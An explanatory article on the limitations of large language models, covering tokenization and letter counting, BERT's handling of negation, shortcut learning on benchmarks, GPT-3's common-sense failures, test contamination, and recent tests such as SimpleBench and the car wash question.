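# The limitations of large language models: false statements, common sense, causal reasoning and the difficulty of seeing inside them

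## How language models are built and how their failures are shown

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following words. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to write, translate, program and look things up. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes those numbers bit by bit until the predictions improve. Whatever the network has learned about grammar or the capital of France comes from predicting text, not from rules or facts that someone wrote into it. This helps explain both what the models do well and some mistakes that hardly any person would make.

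### Tokens and next-word probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are usually whole words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model works on these numbers rather than on letters or words. The usual way to build the list is to start from single characters, merge the pair that most often appears side by side, and repeat until the list is long enough. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The list typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*) and differs from one model to the next.

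The model uses the tokens so far to calculate the probability that each entry on the list comes next. Given Barolo's example opening, "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the other 78% spread over thousands of other tokens. The software then draws one token at random, favoring likelier ones, adds it to the text, and has the model calculate again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence on its own.

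During training, the right answer is always available because it is the next token in the text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the next token was "women" and the model gave it a probability of 6%, the penalty would be −ln 0.06, or about 2.8; at 50%, it would be about 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this penalty over trillions of tokens. The formula does not account for whether a sentence is true, which is one reason models hallucinate, or present plausible falsehoods as fact.

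### Filling a blank and continuing a text

The models described so far read from left to right, but some of the best-known early findings about failure concern another design. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented a Google model that learns by filling in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, blanked out most of those, and trained the network to restore the originals from the words on both sides. In "She put the ___ in the oven", most of the clues to the missing word come after the blank.

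*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which was built at OpenAI. At that point, GPT-3 would have only "She put the" to predict from, and "phone" would be as good a guess as "cake". But it can keep going and write whole pages, which BERT was not built to do.

The two designs were also used differently. BERT had at most 340 million parameters, and researchers fine-tuned it for each task by training a separate copy further on labelled examples. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and needed no retraining. Users put the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues, often with 10 to 100 solved examples before the real question.

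Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which reads text in one direction, did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, or whether one sentence implies another. They suggested that a model that can use the text on both sides of a word may be better suited to such comparisons. Most of today's chatbots nevertheless follow GPT-3's approach, because a model that continues text can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words.

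### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, produces a model that does little besides complete text. Given an instruction, it may continue as though the instruction were the start of a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the standard remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers to some 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

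A language model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation it can do before producing the token. If it must give the answer to a long sum at once, it has to do all the work within one or two tokens. Researchers found that they could get around this limit in arithmetic and logic problems by showing the model examples with the steps written out. The model then writes its own steps, called a chain of thought, and each step becomes input for the next.

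Reasoning models make this a habit. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question an early version of the model wrote 16 attempts, and a simple rule checked the final answers. Nobody graded the steps. Each attempt got a score measured against its own group:

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew much longer.

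Current assistants also use tools. The model writes a request, in a fixed format, to search the web or run a small program. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. OpenAI's GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, point out that this makes it hard to separate the model from the product around it. Someone who types a test question into a chatbot's website may be testing the router and the search engine as well as the model.

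### Counting the letter r in "strawberry"

For some time, chatbots that could write a passable sonnet would say that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is the input format. A tokenizer may split the word into "straw" and "berry" and give the model a number for each. These numbers don't show the spelling, so the model has to learn from other text how its tokens are spelled.

That explanation is correct but incomplete. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that a word's letter count is the sum of the counts in its tokens, so one r in "straw" and two in "berry" make three. Since the list of tokens is finite, a model could in principle store the count for each and add them. Earlier work reviewed in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that token representations carry information about letters, especially in larger models. Yet experiments in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*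 (2025) showed that models that correctly spell out a word letter by letter still struggle to recognise individual letters in it.

Counting seems to be a separate difficulty. In the *CharBench* (2025) tests, performance depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. Because the input format doesn't show the model individual letters, the model has to recall the word's spelling and then count.

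Leading models now get the original question right, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) recorded errors on small variations as late as November 2025. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini made mistakes on made-up or misspelled words, including "strawberry" with an extra r. Those examples were hand-picked, so they give no error rate, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Small open models do far worse. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma counted letters with an accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. A model that can run code can avoid the problem by using a one-line program to count the letters.

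### Four meanings of "limitation"

Writers on language models use "limitation" to mean quite different things, and many arguments in the field come from confusing these meanings.

The simplest meaning is a high error rate, as with the small open models just mentioned, which are bad at counting letters. That rate is a fact about particular models at a particular date.

Unstable performance is harder to spot because the average score may look fine. A model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when someone changes a name or rewords it. This has happened in tests of whether a model can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, could solve many of the standard versions, but slight changes still caused such models to make mistakes.

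Some failures come from a model's design or training objective. Some of GPT-3's failures plausibly arise because it reads text in only one direction, and the use of tokens at least partly explains why models miscount the r's in "strawberry". Brown and colleagues also pointed to the training penalty, which weights every token equally, regardless of how much each word matters. Such failures tend to appear in many models at once, but developers can fix them by changing the design, training differently or adding a tool.

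Impossibility in principle is a far stronger claim. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) derives from this that any language model that must answer this question yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If the model were wrong about only finitely many, say forty, someone could write a program that looked up those forty answers in a table and used the model for the rest. That program would be right in every case, which Turing proved impossible.

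Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their argument is sound over all possible questions, but it applies to every computer program, and a model that is allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid this result. The argument does not establish how often a model will be wrong about the questions people actually ask, or explain why models miscount the letters in "strawberry".

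The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures into three types. Fundamental failures are intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks, application-specific failures occur in domains where people would expect competence, and robustness issues occur when apparently adequate performance breaks down under minor variations. The survey also sorts failures by whether they involve intuitive judgement, formal reasoning such as logic and mathematics, or reasoning about the physical world.

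Song and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They class human-like biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first in the prompt, as fundamental failures that also appear as robustness issues. They list partial remedies for most fundamental failures, including better prompts and further training, so by "fundamental" they mean something much weaker than "impossible".

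### What a wrong or a right answer shows

Most of the evidence about failures is behavioural, meaning that researchers ask a model questions and mark its answers. According to Song and colleagues, someone usually notices a glaring mistake on a simple question, and others then build a larger test to see how general it is. This test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Researchers have to infer what a model can do from its answers, and they can overestimate or underestimate its abilities.

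A model may answer wrongly because of the prompt. Brown and colleagues noted that a bare instruction can be "unfairly hard" even for people. A person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for example, might be unsure what to put in it. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting than their fine-tuned version. A model may also fail because the test accepts only a single word, which prevents it from writing out steps that might have led to the right answer. Similarly, some models can spell a word but cannot pick out its letters, even though both requests draw on the same knowledge.

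Right answers can be just as misleading. One cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3's training text against their benchmarks and flagged 45% of the Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. On inspection, they found 132 of the puzzles in the training data, in a different format. The effect seems to have been small, as the score was only 2.6% lower on the puzzles that were not flagged. Overlap also does not always reveal the answers. They flagged over 90% of the examples in three reading tests, but in every case they inspected, the training data contained the passage and not the questions with their answers.

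Developers may have trained recent models on the strawberry question too. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* includes screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that they did. If so, answering "three" is no longer a sign that a model can count letters.

The other common cause is the shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly answered "1" when asked how many times a letter appears in a word, whatever the word. They would score very well on a test made up only of words that contain the letter once.

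Findings of either kind also go out of date quickly, and many published failures have disappeared in newer models. Research publishing lags behind model releases. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) tracks the age of the models in 1,845 publications that compare language models. In those published in 2026, the median model had been out for 531 days, and 69% of the evaluations used a model at least a year old.

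## BERT and the word "not"

Because BERT learns by restoring missing words, anyone can test its knowledge by deleting a word from a true sentence and checking whether BERT restores it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) did this on a large scale to find out whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a database of facts such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Its test, LAMA, turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, like "Dante was born in ___". The main score is the share of sentences for which the model's top prediction is correct.

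LAMA has about 51,000 facts, most of them from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. BERT-large, the bigger of two versions, got 32.3% of the Wikidata facts right without any training for the test. Software built to extract facts from text got 33.8%, with the advantage that the researchers gave it sentences stating the facts. BERT did best on one-to-one facts, such as which city is a country's capital (74.5%), and worse on everyday facts about things like birds and ponds (19.2%).

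Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound, since a different wording might bring out a fact that the first one missed. BERT's first choice for "Birds have ___" was "wings", but the expected answer was "feathers". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) objects that the scoring tends to overlook such alternatives. According to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), gap-filling tests can also underestimate models that read from left to right, and newer tests ask ordinary questions instead.

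But the scores could also make BERT look better than it is. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to appear together. If so, reversing a sentence's meaning while keeping the names should make little difference to the answer.

### "Birds can" and "Birds cannot"

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tried this by adding "not" or a similar word to LAMA's sentences, which gave them 42,867 negated versions. BERT-large's top three words for "Birds can ___" were "fly", "sing" and "talk". For "Birds cannot ___", they were "fly", "sing" and "speak", and "fly" was more probable than in the original sentence.

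The results across the whole test are less stark than that example. BERT-large's top word stayed the same for 45% and 54% of sentences in the two largest groups of Wikidata facts, for 31% of the everyday facts, and for almost none of the birth dates. Some of the changes were sensible. BERT completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with Toyota and "Lexus is not owned by ___" with Ferrari.

The order in which BERT ranked all the candidate words changed much less. In six of the eight groups, the correlation between the rankings for a sentence and its negation was above 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. Some of that similarity comes from grammar, since both gaps may need a city. So Kassner and Schütze also compared sentences about different people, such as Einstein's birthplace and Newton's. In all but two groups, changing the person altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

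Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for BERT to learn negation. The training sentence most similar to a negative one is often positive, and the word that completes it is wrong for the negative sentence. To test this, they trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites. If a subject was good, the text could state both that it was good and that it was not bad. For 30% of the subjects, they left out either the positive or the negative sentences, so BERT had to infer those from the rest. It got about 90% right on the sentences it had seen and about 20% on the ones left out. The language had as many negative sentences as positive ones, so rarity can't be the whole explanation, at least on this tiny scale.

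In their second test, they put a wrong answer in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT then ranked "talk" first. With "Microsoft?" in front, it answered that Lexus belonged to Microsoft. When the added word was one that BERT had already ranked highly, accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on everyday facts and to almost zero on birthplaces. Random words lowered accuracy much less in most groups of questions. Putting twenty filler sentences like "Good to know" between the misleading word and the question reduced the effect in some groups, but accuracy on birthplaces stayed close to zero.

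Kassner and Schütze assumed that a person would ignore the stray word. Irrelevant information also affects later models, and Song and colleagues list it among the causes of their reasoning failures.

### "A robin is not a bird"

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, borrowed sentences from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language. One set had 72 simple statements like "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". Ettinger compared the probabilities BERT gave to a word that fits the category ("bird") and one that does not ("tree"). BERT always gave the fitting word the higher probability, even in the negative sentences, where that word made the statement false.

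People's brains briefly respond to these sentences in a similar way to BERT. The sentences come from a 1983 experiment on the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word, which reflects how expected the word is. The N400 also indicated that "bird" was the better fit after "A robin is not a". But a person who has read the sentence can then judge whether it is true.

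The sentence is also odd, since hardly anyone has a reason to write that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger therefore added 16 items from a later study, some of them closer to what people would say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large preferred the true word in all the natural negative sentences and in none of the unnatural ones. With so few items the results are rough, but they are evidence against the claim that BERT never responds to "not". Ettinger guessed that statements like the natural ones are more common in the training text. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Language Models Process Negation* that other researchers later found that some models of BERT's type react to negation when they have enough context.

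### Shortcuts in the training data

BERT was more famous for its scores after fine-tuning than for filling gaps, and some of those scores turned out to depend on shortcuts. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever produces right answers on the training examples. If a crude rule works on most of them, fine-tuning does little to make the model learn anything better. This is called shortcut learning, and it goes unnoticed as long as the test questions have the same quirks as the training questions.

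The word "not" was one such quirk in a test of arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two statements connects them. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Ivan Habernal and colleagues, who built the test, had found that some simpler models did no better than guessing. They concluded in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that a model could not solve it by looking at the words alone.

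BERT's best run scored 77%, against about 80% for people without training. Niven and Kao (*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, 2019) found this suspiciously good and looked for clues in the wording. In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contained "not", and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. Other common words were also clues to the right answer. When Niven and Kao deleted the claims and the reasons, leaving no argument to follow, BERT still reached 71%.

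To remove the clues, they added a second version of every item with the claim reversed. The claim in the example became "Google is a harmful monopoly", and the statement that had been wrong was now right. Each telltale word now pointed to the wrong answer as often as to the right one. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, no better than guessing. Habernal's weaker models had failed to find the clues, so the test had looked sound until BERT, a better learner, found them.

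McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, predicted a shortcut before testing for it. Their subject was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Take this pair:

- The judge was paid by the actor.
- The actor paid the judge.

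Every word of the second sentence is in the first, so the rule gives "yes", which is correct. If the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge" and the second stayed the same, the words would still match and the rule would still give "yes". That answer would be wrong, because the judge would be the one paying.

Their test, HANS, has 30,000 such pairs. Half fit the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it, and half break it. BERT, fine-tuned on a standard collection of about 393,000 examples, scored 84% on that collection's own test. On HANS it was almost always right when the answer was "yes", but did far worse than guessing when the answer was "no". It got 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". People find some of the sentences hard too, and workers recruited online averaged 76%. But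 they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's lopsided results.

The training examples favored the rule, with 2,158 supporting it and 261 contradicting it. Those 261 were also weaker evidence against the rule than they look, because about half had a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern.

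### What fine-tuning repaired

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples in the style of HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its score on the standard test stayed at 84%. This is good evidence that the design of the network was not the main obstacle, since BERT could tell who paid whom once the training examples required it.

It is less clear whether BERT had learned the general point, because the new examples followed the same sentence patterns as the test. When the researchers held some patterns back, BERT coped with some of them, including sentences opening with an adverb like "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was "yes". The added examples still included many passives where the answer was "no", so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another, answering "no" to passives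 in general.

Kassner and Schütze also fine-tuned BERT to label sentences in their artificial language true or false, and it labelled 100% of the unseen sentences correctly. So BERT can learn what "not" does from labelled examples. But judging a complete sentence is a different task from filling a gap, and a language with only 20 adjectives is an easy test.

### Negation in current models

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews work from 2023 in which larger models were sometimes less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. Only fine-tuning on instructions eased this trend. The paper also cites a 2026 audit of ethical decisions in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation, and every time when the negation was compound.

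Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They made about 105,000 pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and tested eight models. When a model answered the original correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The open models ranged from 37% to 71%, and within Google's Gemma 3 family the larger versions did better. These rates are not comparable with BERT's, because Kassner and Schütze also counted sentences whose original version BERT had got wrong.

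These rates are also unlikely to match how often assistants misread "not" in everyday use. The researchers screened the questions for grammar and clarity but deliberately kept unnatural ones. Someone who types "What is not the capital of Spain?" may well have made a mistake, and "Madrid" could be the helpful reply.

Zhou and colleagues used prompts that leave less room for this excuse, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a ___". Given two possible answers, six open models favoured the right one for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but in about half of all cases the shift was too small to put the right answer ahead. This was partly because the models' later layers promoted familiar associations, like the one between flying and birds.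 When Zhou and colleagues stopped those layers from drawing on most of the earlier words, a Mistral model's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45% to 66%. The two models they studied most closely have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the details may differ in large commercial models.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar tug-of-war in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. A "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a stock alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for capitals. The model tends to get this wrong when it is very confident of the original answer, or when the stock alternative is the answer to avoid. They therefore trained the model to correct more strongly when it was more confident. It then changed its answer on 97% of questions of the kind used in training, up from 58%, and on 85% of other questions, up from 47%.

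Ordinary fine-tuning produced almost the same gains, but it did so by teaching the model to repeat a stock answer. On the kind of question used in training, about 92% of the model's answers within a category were now the same word. When the stock answer was the one to avoid, the model changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before the training. Yoon and colleagues' method raised that figure to 40%, but even then the model repeated the wrong answer in most of those cases.

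## GPT-3 and questions of everyday common sense

A reader needs only the sentence "The judge was paid by the actor" to work out who got the money. But much ordinary language relies on facts that nobody mentions. When someone complains that a table is too wide for the door, the listener already knows that a table can go through on its side.

AI researchers use "common sense" to mean unstated knowledge of objects, people and ordinary events, and the ability to use it in a new situation. *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (2023) quotes a definition by Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque that stresses this ability, the "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" for practical goals. By that standard, a model that can state that ice melts must also take this into account when someone in a story puts ice in a hot pan.

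Text may be a poor source of common-sense knowledge because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Recipe writers, for example, don't tell cooks to keep the bowl the right way up. Researchers call this overrepresentation of surprising facts relative to routine ones reporting bias. It is unclear how much harm it does, because text also implies many facts that it never states. A model trained on text about pencils tucked behind ears and toasters on kitchen counters has some basis for guessing that a toaster is heavier than a pencil. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 lacked a lot of context about the world because it had no experience of video or physical interaction, though there is a broader dispute about whether text alone can teach meaning.

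### Grape juice, a table saw and the eyes of the sun

Brown and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-3 had special difficulty with everyday physics, on questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" It nonetheless set a record on PIQA, a benchmark about physical tasks around the house, scoring 82.8% against 79.4% for the best earlier model. People still scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-3. Brown and colleagues marked GPT-3's score with an asterisk because some of the test material may have been in its training data.

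The best-known criticism came from Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran their prompts. In one prompt from their *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. You can't smell anything because you have a cold, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, you want to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. A table saw is built into a bench, so it can't cut a standing door.

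Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 learns which words go together and nothing about the world. On their account, it produced "You are now dead" because phrases like that often follow sentences about drinking something you can't smell. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which lists all their prompts, gives this explanation some support. They also tried the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. When the software always took the most probable next token, the drinker ended up in hospital each time, and they marked all three answers as successes. But with grape juice, the drinker died. The three successes are therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 had learned what bleach does, because it may have been completing a poisoning story regardless of what was in the glass.

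Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, tested it with short questions and reported the results in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020). GPT-3 correctly answered how many eyes a giraffe has and whom Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. Lacker guessed that it could answer the giraffe question because some web page mentions a giraffe's eyes, so he asked about things too mundane to write down. GPT-3 got four of five weight comparisons right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker's guess fits that mistake but fits the other four answers less well, since GPT-3 correctly compared a paper clip with a can of soda, which hardly any web page does.

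Lacker then asked questions that made no sense. GPT-3 replied that the sun and a blade of grass each have one eye, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It also named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. It never replied that a question made no sense or that it didn't know the answer.

### Chosen failures and better prompts

These examples do not show how often GPT-3 fails. Marcus and Davis designed their prompts to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3. If the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt and kept no record of it. They ran the remaining prompts, mostly at two settings, for a total of 157 tests, which produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless" and asked others not to use the list as a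 benchmark.

Every prompt had failed during screening in the game, yet GPT-3 succeeded in nearly half of the tests when Marcus and Davis ran it directly. Small changes in the setup evidently mattered a lot. At the second setting, which allowed some randomness, GPT-3 continued the table story by having you take the table apart, which they counted as a success. The magazine article printed only the version with the saw.

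Lacker acknowledged that the results also depended on the prompt. Each session opened with OpenAI's standard examples, which were five factual questions with straight answers. Because GPT-3 continues the text it is given, it was likely to answer Lacker's questions in the same way. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added an introduction in which he wrote that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also included two examples of nonsense, and GPT-3 then began to reject Lacker's questions.

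Arram Sabeti tested a longer version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the mistakes on sensible questions involved information that GPT-3 couldn't have had, such as a stranger's email password. But it also rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense, and adding two sensible ones solved the problem. GPT-3 also rejected three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii, because one of the nonsense examples had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii. These shortcuts resemble those BERT picked up in fine-tuning, but GPT-3 picked them up from a handful of examples in the prompt.

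Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sensible questions from nonsense. To check, Davis allowed three kinds of reply: an answer, "I don't know" for sensible questions, and "yo be real" for nonsense. GPT-3 labeled as nonsense a question about whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" to the questions of whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis judged from a very small sample that GPT-3 did better than chance but was unreliable.

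### Can a prompt show that knowledge is missing?

The writer Gwern Branwen got good answers from GPT-3 on many questions it had supposedly failed. Branwen concluded that sampling a model's answers can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If one prompt fails, another might work, and nobody can try them all.

The first half of the rule holds only if a right answer is unlikely to be luck. Marcus and Davis themselves fixed the grape juice example by having GPT-3 choose between "dangerous" and "safe". GPT-3 chose "safe", but a random guess would be right half the time. Before crediting GPT-3 with knowledge, one would want to check that it chooses "dangerous" when the same question is about bleach.

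Open questions are better evidence. Suppose a model answers "14" to six plus eight in three tries out of ten. A model that picked at random from the numbers 1 to 20 would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so the first model has almost certainly learned something about the sum, even though it is usually wrong.

Wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks knowledge, but repeated failure is still evidence, particularly when the same prompt works on similar questions. Sabeti's prompt worked well for plain facts and nonsense questions, yet with it GPT-3 answered that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars. Different wording might have fixed this, but until someone finds it, the reasonable conclusion is that GPT-3 either lacked this knowledge or couldn't easily use it.

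Marcus and Davis also objected, on practical grounds, that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. A user can keep rewording the question about grape juice until GPT-3 answers correctly, but only if they already know that the juice is harmless. This doesn't refute Branwen's rule, which concerns what a model has learned, but for most users it matters more whether they can rely on the answers.

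### The same prompts two years later

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022) replied in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They reran the whole set, now 80 prompts at one setting, and successes rose from 45% to 50%. The newer model no longer said that drinking grape juice would be fatal, and it correctly answered that the table should go through the door sideways. But it failed a problem the 2020 model had solved, answering that six frogs minus two plus three makes five instead of seven.

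Those percentages probably understate the improvement, because Davis and Marcus graded strictly even though they found the new answers much less bizarre. In one story, a diner has soup but no spoon. GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus marked this answer as a failure because it included the fork.

Retesting published examples could also exaggerate how much GPT-3 had improved on new questions, if workers had corrected its answers to those examples. In *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), Gary Smith described a question that had earlier drawn rambling nonsense and later got the same sensible answer every time. He suspected that hired workers were correcting known failures. OpenAI openly hired contractors to write model answers, as Ouyang and colleagues describe, but this doesn't establish that the contractors worked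 through its critics' examples.

### The trophy and the suitcase

A fairer test would need many questions, with answers that a model can't get from word associations. Levesque had proposed one in 2011, the Winograd schema. The best-known example is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Grammar allows either reading of both sentences, but people choose the right one because they know what it takes for one thing to fit inside another. A crude rule, such as always picking the first noun, gets one sentence of each pair wrong.

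Brown and colleagues could test GPT-3 on these without asking it anything. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compared the probabilities of the words that followed:

- *P*("is too big", given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy")
- *P*("is too big", given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase")

GPT-3's answer was the candidate that made the ending more probable. Without being shown any solved examples, GPT-3 got 88.3% of 273 schemas right, where guessing would give about 50%. A smaller model fine-tuned for such puzzles reached 90.1%. Some of the schemas were in GPT-3's training data, but that seems to have made little difference to its score.

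Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted that high scores showed common sense, because they suspected that the wording of the puzzles gave many answers away. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, "predators" goes with "lions" in almost any text, so a model can answer correctly without considering who ate whom. The researchers built a much larger set of puzzles called WinoGrande and used an algorithm to remove those that such associations could solve. GPT-3 scored 70.2% on it without examples and 77.7% with them. People scored 94.0%, so the new puzzles weren't much harder for anyone who understood them.

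Davis helped develop the original Winograd Schema Challenge. By the time of *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis was "confident that GPT-3 would do well" on Winograd schemas and was collecting its failures on short stories instead.

### Trick questions and the car wash

Newer tests often include questions where the obvious method gives a wrong answer, and a model can avoid the mistake only by using an everyday fact. SimpleBench has over 200 such questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. In one sample question, someone drops ice cubes into a pan while frying an egg, and the model must say how many whole cubes remain after three minutes. The question includes enough numbers for a small sum, but the sum is irrelevant because the ice will have melted.

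OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark by November 2025 with 76.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable led in June 2026 with 81.9%. The human average is 83.7%, but it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. With so few people, the 1.8-point gap between Claude Fable and the human average is very weak evidence that people do better. The models also get a prompt designed to bring out their best performance, so they may do worse when someone asks casually.

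In early 2026, a much simpler question spread online: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to the nearest car wash, 50 meters away? Many chatbots advised walking. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it means* quotes one reply, which explained that starting the car and finding a space would take longer than the walk. That is good advice for almost any other errand at that distance, but here the car has to be at the car wash, a fact the question leaves unstated.

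Opper, a company that sells AI software, asked 53 models the question and made them choose one of the two answers. On the first run, 42 chose to walk. Opper reported that when it asked each model ten more times, only five were consistently right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time, as was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Davis and Marcus had warned about this kind of deterioration between versions.

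Opper also had a polling firm put the question to 10,000 people. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that only 71.5% chose to drive, which was still better than 48 of the models. The other 28.5% presumably knew that the car has to be at the car wash, and answered too quickly. A single wrong answer from a model doesn't prove that it lacks this knowledge either, but ten wrong answers out of ten are hard to explain as carelessness.

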